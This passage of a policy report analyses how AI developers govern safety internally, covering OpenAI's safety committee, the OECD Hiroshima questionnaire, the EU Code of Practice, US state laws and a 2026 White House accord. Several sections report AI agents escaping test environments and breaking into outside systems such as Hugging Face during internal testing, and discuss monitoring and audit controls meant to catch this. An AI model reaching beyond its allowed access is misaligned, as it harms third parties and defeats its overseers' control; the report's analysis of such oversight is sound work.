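The claims Smalley describes are based on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on the memorandum. One possible reason is that the memorandum gives the committee strong powers but does not specify when it must use them. If OpenAI's directors never learned of a danger, it would be hard to show that they had put shareholders ahead of the mission.

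### A substitute for control, or a gap in it?

On a harsher view of this history, OpenAI's safety bodies took the place of real control. OpenAI had a framework, an advisory group and a committee to show regulators, and its disclosures on the White House commitments scored highest of all the signatories. Meanwhile, executives refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips and told worried employees that the tests had to keep to schedule. OpenAI had also promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated the text for 17 months.

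This view does not easily explain the committee's two formal delays, or what happened in August 2026. OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking, and paused many of the training and testing jobs involving it until they met a stricter security standard. The pause was expensive, and it was at least close to what the framework required. But OpenAI acted only weeks after a public disaster, while states were demanding answers, so the framework was not the only pressure on it. OpenAI also had to work out the safeguards for a critical model as it went along, because it had never written them into the framework. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

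A more favourable view is that the safety bodies were real but did not cover internal testing. OpenAI ran the hacking tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A review of the finished product might therefore have missed the danger.

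OpenAI's own rules weaken this defence. The committee's mandate covers the "development and deployment" of models, and the Preparedness Framework applies to models that the company uses internally, so on paper the safety bodies were already responsible for much of this work. But a launch has a date and needs approval, whereas staff could start, stop and resume these tests without anyone having to consult the committee.

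This gap explains the events of July better than the idea that every safety body was for show. The Superalignment team's shortage of computing power is closer to substitution, since OpenAI got credit for a large commitment but gave the team much less. The employees' e-mails also make the gap harder to excuse. Weak monitoring of internal tests could have been an oversight before anyone raised the problem, but OpenAI chose to continue it after the warnings.

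Evidence of what the committee knew would change this judgement. If someone told its members in May or June that agents were escaping their test environments and the members did nothing, the committee was much weaker than its record of delays suggests. If nobody told them, its right of approval was of little use, because they could not object to tests whose dangers they did not know about. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether anyone told the members, in the first annual public report that the memorandum requires.

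## Pledges followed by reports or by law

OpenAI's duty to publish a report is unusual, because most of the pledges described so far let each company decide what to tell the public and when. Governments have followed a few pledges with firmer measures, either a questionnaire with public answers or a law on the same subject. Both give a company a practical reason to decide who is responsible for AI risk, because an official or a customer may ask.

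### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In late 2023 the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The fifth of the code's 11 actions covers internal governance. It calls for risk management policies, processes that make people accountable for carrying them out, and training so that staff know their duties. It does not call for any particular post or committee.

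The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire for organisations. The OECD publishes the answers but does not assess them.

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has eight questions on organisational governance. The broadest is how the organisation has "embedded" AI risk management in its governance framework and when it updates its policies. The others cover staff training, public communication, incident records, sharing information and research, and technical standards. A company could answer all eight without revealing who can stop a release. It did have to confirm that its answers were truthful to the best of its knowledge, which could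 matter if a state sued over a false answer.

### Roles and committees in the first reports

Nineteen organisations had reported by the end of April 2025. Most had added AI risk to their existing risk management or set up a separate framework for it, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. Some described oversight by their boards, and some used outside auditors or expert panels. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which covers 20 reports, also mentions dedicated teams and specialised committees. Neither summary gives the number of organisations with each of these structures.

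*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 reports, 9 to 60 pages long, from organisations that had little in common. Eighteen came from large enterprises, three came from organisations with fewer than ten people, and one of the earliest came from a South Korean school. Telecoms operators and IT service firms described ethics committees and legal reviews within their ordinary risk management, but wrote little about the dangers of frontier models. Business technology companies described dedicated AI safety teams. Many small developers described their testing thoroughly but gave few details of their governance.

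The developers of the largest models had the most to report, but their answers were not the most informative. Some wrote at length about governance but relied on documents they had already published and were vague about how the policies worked in practice. Others gave short answers with links. If a company later edits a linked page, readers can no longer use the report to check what its governance looked like in 2025.

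Most organisations also did not clearly distinguish what they already did from what they were planning or piloting, so a reader cannot tell whether a committee in one of these reports is operating, exists only on paper or is only intended. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without asking how.

Participation was selective too. Seventeen organisations helped design the questionnaire, but fewer than half of them had reported by the time of the review. Meta, Mistral and Amazon's cloud business helped design it but were not among the first 19 to report. Other companies could not take part because the rules excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based.

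### Whether the form changed anything inside

The best evidence on this comes from *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025). In April and May 2025 they interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and seven Japanese companies. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers themselves.

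Many of the companies described internal benefits. To answer the questions, they had to collect information from several departments, which led those departments to compare their practices and develop a shared understanding of who was accountable. Participants gave the OECD similar accounts, and several said the exercise had unexpectedly clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Supporters of pledges expect public reporting to have this effect.

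The effect of filling in the form depended on how much the company had already documented. Some interviewees mostly rearranged information already public, so their companies probably learned little. Others had to gather new data and write new documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved, which may mean the form involved work they hadn't done before.

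Clearer roles are still a modest result. Ema and colleagues do not report that the questionnaire led any company to create a committee, appoint a risk officer or give anyone a veto. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes each, and people who have just spent weeks on a report have a motive to believe the work was worthwhile. Interviews a year later with the engineers and lawyers who supplied the answers would be a better test, because those employees would know whether their departments kept talking to one another.

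The companies' other motives for reporting had less to do with internal governance. Some wanted to show international bodies that they followed emerging norms, some hoped to influence regulation, and some wanted a document to give to business customers. The customer motive may last the longest, because a customer can ask for an updated report before renewing a contract. One interviewee thought interest from shareholders and institutional investors would be a strong incentive to report.

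Most companies did not want outsiders to grade them. When Ema and colleagues presented sample criteria and a trial ranking at a meeting in Tokyo, some participants objected strongly. The researchers accepted that crude rankings could discourage companies from volunteering and suggested leaving audits to other schemes. Participants also told the OECD that ranking could penalise honesty. This concern is reasonable, because a company that admits its safety committee is only a pilot would score lower than one that leaves this out. But without any grading, a company with a strong committee gets no more credit than one that only describes its committee well.

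### The second questionnaire

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, launched in late May 2026, deals with governance much more directly than the previous version. An organisation ticks which bodies take part in governing AI risk, such as the board, executives or a governance committee, and then has to explain which of them only advise, which can decide, and who has final accountability. A separate question covers who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence that person needs and who must sign off. Another covers which team or role oversees secure testing, the responsibility that proved important at OpenAI two months later.

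These questions come close to distinguishing a working structure from one that exists only on paper, but they omit some important points. The list of bodies does not include internal audit, and a confidential channel for staff concerns appears only as an example of a training method. No question in the governance section covers when a company set up a committee or whether the committee has ever changed a decision. Bogen and colleagues had recommended asking whether safety teams are independent of product teams, and encouraging companies to explain how their governance had changed over time. Such explanations would have helped to separate new structures from old ones.

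*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's 100 largest companies respond to AI risks, makes the more basic criticism that the new version still does not require organisations to disclose which risks they face or which safeguard addresses each risk. A company could describe an impressive committee without naming any of the risks the committee is supposed to prevent.

The tick boxes do make gaps easier to count. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, looks at 31 new reports. Twenty-six of the organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of those, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks that agents pose, and six report none. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach.

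More than 50 organisations had promised to complete the new form, according to the OECD. The 31 reports arrived between June and September, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gives 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for its next full analysis, so the others still have time. Not reporting has mild consequences. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that an organisation that has not reported for over a year can lose its place on a public list, and that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.

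### China's AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, and an updated version followed in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The commitments ask each company to name a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams. Whether a company has named such a leader is a yes-or-no question, so an outsider could check it more easily than most promises about governance.

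There is little evidence in English about what the companies did next, and it is unclear when Alibaba and Zhipu started their safety teams. Western researchers also find Chinese governance hard to study. Rost, for example, left China out of a comparison of AI governance arrangements because a fair assessment would have meant reading regulations in Chinese.

Even when a team's starting date is known, the team might exist more because of regulation than because of the pledge. Since March 2022, Chinese rules have required companies that run recommendation algorithms to have internal management systems and enough specialist staff. Many large Chinese AI developers run services that these rules cover, so they already needed people to do similar work.

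### The EU's AI Pact

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later. To fill the gap, the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited companies to join a voluntary AI Pact, and more than 100 had signed by September. The first signatories included Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Apple or Meta.

Every signatory made three core promises: to adopt an AI governance strategy, to identify AI systems that the Act would probably treat as high-risk, and to improve staff's understanding of AI. The strategy was meant both to encourage the use of AI in the organisation and to work towards complying with the Act, so a company could write one that is mainly about getting employees to use more AI. The promise also doesn't specify who should own the strategy or what authority that person should have.

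The EU AI Act is more specific than the AI Pact, the voluntary pledge that prepared companies for it. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, including an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A company that expected to fall under this rule would have needed to assign those responsibilities whether or not it joined the Pact. Signing may have helped by leading it to start a year early, but the law would have been the main reason for the work.

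### Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed promise on internal governance that frontier developers have made to any government. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those that could pose "systemic risks" under the Act, such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

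Commitment 8 of that chapter concerns the allocation of responsibility. A signatory has to assign four kinds:

| Responsibility | What it involves | An arrangement that the Code presumes to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with duties passed down to their managers |
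| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help where appropriate |

This is the three lines model, with the board above it. Some existing arrangements would not satisfy the third row. At Anthropic, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer has also been the chief science officer, so the company could not rely on that post alone to fill the Code's monitoring role. A signatory may choose a different arrangement that suits its structure, but it then loses the presumption of compliance.

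Commitment 8 also requires signatories to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is more specific than the Seoul text, and the mention of computing power recalls the dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team.

Under the last part, a company should have a healthy risk culture. The Code lists some signs of one: staff can challenge decisions about risk, the people who assess risk are independent enough to be unbiased, and employees use the internal reporting channels and see the company act on their reports. The company should also remind workers of its whistleblower policy every year, and should not retaliate against those who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. Most of these signs concern what people do, so they are better evidence of a working structure than a charter would be.

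Signatories send their full safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where this is needed to deal with the risks. The public may therefore never learn who holds the four responsibilities at a particular company. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American factories kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely, so AI companies may be more likely to keep theirs if the AI Office reads their frameworks, even if they are never fined.

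### The signatories and Meta

By December 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, according to Bengio and colleagues. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code contained measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Kaplan had a reasonable argument on governance. The relevant article of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not mention a board committee, a chief risk officer or internal audit. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of good risk management. The Code's drafters expanded this brief example into a full allocation of responsibilities.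 But because signing is voluntary, a company that found Commitment 8 excessive could decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it complied with the Act.

Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the Code, with companies that signed provides only weak evidence of the Code's effect, because Meta is a single company and the Act applies to it anyway. Signatories also did not consistently receive better governance grades from the Future of Life Institute. Meta ranked below some of them but above two, xAI and Mistral. Meta also named two executives responsible for its frontier framework without having signed the Code.

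Google's conduct is more revealing because it can be compared with its earlier practice. By the start of August 2025, Google had signed the Code and so promised to allocate responsibility clearly. The next month it removed the names of the three councils from its frontier safety framework, which made its public account of responsibility less clear. It may have given the AI Office a fuller version, in which case the Code improved what the regulator knows, but the public lost information it used to have.

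### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model and which "internal governance practices" ensure that it carries out the framework's processes.

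SB 53 does not specify those practices. A company does not have to appoint a risk officer or create a board committee. An earlier draft required independent audits, but the final law does not. A large developer could probably satisfy the governance requirement with a paragraph much like those that companies wrote after Seoul. Under SB 53, however, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company does not do what its paragraph describes.

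The law is more precise about staff concerns. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning like the one OpenAI's employees sent to executives would then have a route to the board. The channel is only for employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on a product team might not qualify.

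SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The company must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from this use and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. These rules had applied for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a legal duty to describe internal controls did not ensure that they worked.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also required each developer to make named senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated changes that brought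 the law closer to California's, which leaves more of the design to the company.

Illinois has gone furthest on audits with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could fill the gap that Gomez and colleagues found in checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks. An annual outside audit doesn't replace an internal audit team, but it would give a company a reason to hire one, if only to find problems before the outside auditor does.

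### Why pledges can no longer take all the credit

The dates show how quickly the explanations multiplied:

| From | Pledge or law | What it asks for inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Hiroshima code | Risk policies, accountability processes and staff training |
| September 2024 | EU AI Pact | An AI governance strategy |
| December 2024 | Chinese commitments | A safety leader and specialised teams |
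| August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models, with the voluntary Code | For signatories to the safety chapter, four assigned responsibilities, with resources and a healthy risk culture |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Published governance practices and an anonymous channel for staff |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework |
| January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 | Rules similar to California's, with independent audits from 2028 |

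Suppose a large American developer appoints a chief risk officer in March 2026. It promised accountable governance at Seoul and signed the European Code, California requires it to describe its governance, and Illinois may soon subject it to audits. Any of these could explain the appointment, and the company will probably cite whichever reflects best on it. Meta's two named executives and OpenAI's second framework both belong to this period.

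Companies also prepare for laws before they pass. The EU's AI Act was final by mid-2024, and in August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed a month later. Six months before the deadline for the Seoul frameworks, a developer's lawyers could already expect some kind of legal duty. The prospect of regulation may explain why companies thought the frameworks worth writing, though the deadline affected when they appeared.

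In some cases, a pledge would be a more plausible cause of a new governance structure. The main duties in California and New York do not apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. If a smaller signatory with no business in Europe set up a safety committee in 2026, neither those duties nor the EU's would be the likely reason, although pressure from customers might be. A pledge would also be a more plausible cause of a structure that goes well beyond what any law requires, such as a committee with an unconditional veto over releases. Even then, researchers would need to find out whether the company had planned it before signing.

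### Were the pledges drafts of the laws?

Supporters can reply that if the laws grew out of the pledges, the pledges deserve part of the credit for whatever the laws achieve. Wildeford made the same argument about airlines.

There is good evidence that voluntary pledges shaped the later framework requirements. Anthropic's policy and the Seoul pledge came first, and the European Code and SB 53 then made frameworks central to their rules. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators noted that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it argued that the requirements would formalise what it and other developers were already doing.

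The Hiroshima questionnaire also draws on pledges. Its 2026 version refers to the Seoul commitments in the questions about risk thresholds, and takes two of its topics from commitments made at a summit in New Delhi. Companies that signed those pledges will now answer questions about them if they choose to fill in the questionnaire, which is also voluntary.

The evidence is much weaker for internal governance. The White House and Seoul texts left out most of what Commitment 8 contains, so its drafters had to look elsewhere. The result resembles risk management in banks much more than anything AI companies had promised. Research on the pledges may have helped the drafters, since Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the proposal for grading safety frameworks, was a vice-chair of the group that worked on the Code's governance rules.

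In California, too, legislation did not simply follow voluntary promises, since a state senator introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul commitments. The version the legislature passed would have required developers to make senior staff responsible for compliance and to hire independent auditors every year. In his veto message, the governor objected mainly that the bill singled out large, expensive models without considering how people used them. He did not argue that voluntary pledges made it unnecessary. The law that followed contained neither requirement and was closer to what companies had already promised.

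The pledges probably made it easier to pass a law requiring companies to publish frameworks, because companies that had already done so could hardly call it impossible. The pledges may also have helped set the limit of what legislators required. SB 53 shares the main weakness of Seoul's Commitment VI, since each company still decides what its internal governance should look like. Illinois has since added the audits that California dropped, although companies had not pledged to accept them.

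## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Some reports call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

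Almost all of the accord is about how a company checks its own AI work. The White House commitments of 2023 barely addressed this, and the Seoul commitments covered it in one paragraph. The European Code of Practice goes into more detail than the accord, but it exists to help companies comply with a law.

Recent incidents probably explain the new emphasis. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. Each problem arose during testing, before any launch decision.

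### The four layers

The accord requires each company to set up "four layers of controls and audits". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording, which fits the three lines model only loosely:

| Layer | What the company has to do | Nearest part of the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment; stop them from hacking into other systems | First line |
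| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Second line or internal audit |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | None, since it is outside the company |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure that someone fixes any problems | The board, above all three lines |

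Suppose a model still in training escapes its test environment. The first layer should detect this. The internal team should already have checked that the monitoring covers every test, including those staff set up in a hurry. The external auditor repeats some of those checks, and the directors read the reports and ask why a gap found in May is still open in July. OpenAI seems to have lacked much of this when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

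The internal team's place in the three lines model is unclear. The fourth layer mentions "internal and external auditors", which suggests the team is an internal audit function. But the team also has to make sure problems are fixed, which is normally a job for managers. An auditor who helps repair a monitoring system in March would be judging their own work if they audited it in June. A company could avoid this by having one group oversee the repairs and another audit them, but the accord requires only one team.

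Under the accord, companies must "empower" this team, but the reported text does not define the team's powers. The 2023 commitments used the same word about trust and safety teams and did not define their powers either. The reported text also does not name a responsible executive, set a budget, give anyone the right to stop a release, provide a channel for staff concerns or require a company to publish its auditor's findings.

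### The deadlines

The accord set no dates. Five days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would lead it. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October the task force had begun work on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents.

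The task force met the companies on 3 December, and that evening the White House published a list of deadlines on the social network X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
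- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement, some of which is worded more loosely than the accord. In the statement, each company only "will aim to have" its board committee meet. The team and the auditor are there "to monitor model safety", whereas under the accord they check whether the company's own monitoring works. Any frontier developer with a safety team could say it already monitors model safety, so a company might meet the December deadline by renaming an existing team.

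As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and still have no audit a year later.

Reports differ on how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse calls them binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, while Stan says the pledges remain voluntary. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, which makes "binding" hard to justify.

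Several companies that made the Seoul commitments published frameworks within about a week of each other before the Paris summit, which suggests that even an unenforced deadline has some effect. But they had almost nine months to write a document, while the accord's signatories had four weeks from the meeting to form a team and hire an auditor. The signatories may have started in September, but a company that had not would struggle to build a team with real authority by 31 December.

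### What each signatory already had

The table shows what was publicly known about each company in early December 2026. "Before" means the company had something close to the layer before it signed. A layer marked "Unknown" may still exist, because companies do not publicly describe all their committees.

| Company | Internal controls | Internal team that checks them | External auditor or evaluator | Independent board committee |
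|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before | Partly before: a Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helped to lead research | Partly before: outside reviews of risk reports. Since: METR staff inside the company | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Before, with gaps in internal testing | Partly before: the Safety Advisory Group | Partly before: outside investigation of the July attack. Since: four embedded assessors | Before: the Safety and Security Committee |
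| Google | Before | Unknown | Partly before: outside tests of some models | Unknown; a council that includes directors gives advice |
| Meta | Before | Partly before: a Director of Alignment and Risk | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Before, on paper | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Before, on paper | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

All six companies had published a frontier safety framework before they signed, so the basic idea of internal controls did not come from the accord. The accord adds most in other areas, such as board oversight of risk and internal audit. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks in 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six that did well on having a board committee to oversee risk, and none scored above 50 per cent on internal audit.

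The lack of a board committee responsible for AI safety may be the easiest gap to close. Nasdaq requires its listed companies to have an independent audit committee, and the accord does not call for a new committee. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google's parent company could therefore each add AI safety to their audit committee's agenda. Those directors would know how to question an auditor but might not be able to judge a test of a model's hacking ability. At Meta, they would also be overseeing Mark Zuckerberg, who is the chief executive, chair of the board and controlling shareholder.

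xAI's position is harder to work out. The accord lists xAI, but the December statement lists SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in its place. If the committee belongs to SpaceX's board, its members will have rockets and satellites to think about as well as AI models.

Meta is probably the best test of whether the accord has any effect. It refused to sign the European Code, which describes similar arrangements. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the policy statements of five large developers and found that Meta's did not mention external audits. If Meta hires an auditor by the end of December, the accord will be the most likely reason, although Meta could also be preparing for the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Anthropic had outside reviewers before the accord, so if it hired an auditor, that would be much weaker evidence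 of the accord's effect.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft already had more of the governance structure than most of the signatories. Its framework described internal audit, board oversight and an anonymous channel for staff.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories have let outside assessors into their companies since September. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

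OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such access could reveal much that outsiders have been unable to find out. Someone who works in the building can learn that a team tested the wrong version of a model, or that managers decided to resume a test after an alarm. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR can publish an objection, but Anthropic set the terms of its access.

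The accord probably did not cause Anthropic's arrangement. The two were only 16 days apart, a short time to settle access, confidentiality and redaction. METR had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, and by July 2026 the company's scaling policy had detailed rules on choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic may have known in advance what the accord would contain, but it was already moving towards outside review.

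OpenAI had more time to act after signing, but it also had more reasons to act that were unrelated to the accord. It was under pressure over the July attack and had already brought in outside investigators, and Anthropic's announcement added pressure to offer something similar. The accord may have affected the timing or helped someone inside OpenAI argue for acting. But Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the same text and do not appear to have announced anything comparable, so signing alone was not enough.

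It is also unclear whether these assessors count as the accord's third layer. The external auditor is supposed to judge whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work. A group that studies whether a model has hidden aims may never check whether alerts reach the right people.

### Who counts as an auditor

The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" but does not say who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, because there are no rules on the assessor's expertise, independence or conflicts of interest. A company might hire the firm that helped to design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers might then take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

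Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors. A second commentary from the audit industry, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would protect the public, as well as careful auditors who face cheaper, careless competitors. Both writers have a commercial interest in what they propose, but that does not make them wrong. Outside certification in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had similar limits, since a certifier could confirm that a company had a plan but not that the plan worked.

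The signatories have different ideas of what an audit should involve. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals on independence, including assigning assessors at random so that a company could not pick a friendly one. Google prefers annual audits by established audit firms, focused at first on whether a company had followed its own stated process. OpenAI thinks every state law should require independent audits.

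Google's version would fill a gap, but it would not show whether a company's framework was effective. An accountant could confirm that Google's reviewers held every meeting and signed every form, even if the tests those reviewers relied on had missed a dangerous ability. Technical evaluators might find the ability but fail to notice that a committee never meets. Desai argues that an assessment needs both kinds of expertise, but the accord lets a company choose one.

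### Does the accord take the place of a law?

Critics have good grounds for concern about the accord, which has no enforcement mechanism. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though the accord signed that day relies on outside auditors.

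The timing strengthens the criticism, because the summer's incidents had alarmed the public and several developers were asking for more government involvement. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power to block a dangerous model. Google proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models before a major release, and OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre. On this view, the government could have asked for much more but accepted less than some signatories had publicly offered. Because Trump signed the accord himself, his administration also has a reason to call it a success.

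The experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz are consistent with this, since voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when a whole industry joined. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

There was also legislation to displace. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December, describes three major proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

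| Proposal | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies; makes developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others; lets the government require limits on how fast abilities grow |

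Under the accord, by contrast, nobody outside the company can block anything.

Supporters can reply that the accord allows for legislation. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that the companies will take the steps whether or not a law requires them. Zuckerberg told reporters, "this is a start". However, Meta's own policy rejects government review before a release, and Zuckerberg has argued that delaying a release by even a month could make the United States lose its lead. Meta and Anthropic may therefore disagree about what should follow the accord.

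Speed is a better argument for the accord. If the companies meet their deadlines, each will have an external auditor about three months after signing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after Congress passed it, and the first audits under the Illinois law are due in 2028. An imperfect auditor who arrives in January could still find a monitoring fault that would otherwise last for years. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also describes the accord as a positive step in many ways, but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

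Supporters can also question whether the accord displaced any legislation. A pledge can displace a law only if that law would otherwise have passed, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that changes in the technology and a lack of consensus had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The president also opposed legislation, so the likely alternative in September was no federal measure. The accord also did not end the debate, since all three proposals were still under consideration two months later.

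The next few months will provide better evidence, because Democrats will lead the Congress that meets in January. If opponents of the bills argue that the accord has already dealt with the problem, and undecided members repeat the argument, the critics will have a strong case. If a bill's sponsors use the companies' new teams and auditors to show that its requirements are practical, the accord will have helped. The accord could also make a law easier to pass while limiting it to the four layers, much as earlier pledges may have done with California's SB 53.

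Deception law provides a little enforcement, because it best covers precise factual claims about safety, such as "We have hired an external auditor." The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so he almost certainly knows about them. But that role may make him slower to accuse a signatory of misleading the public than state attorneys general, who have no such tie.

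### The Dumfries House Principles

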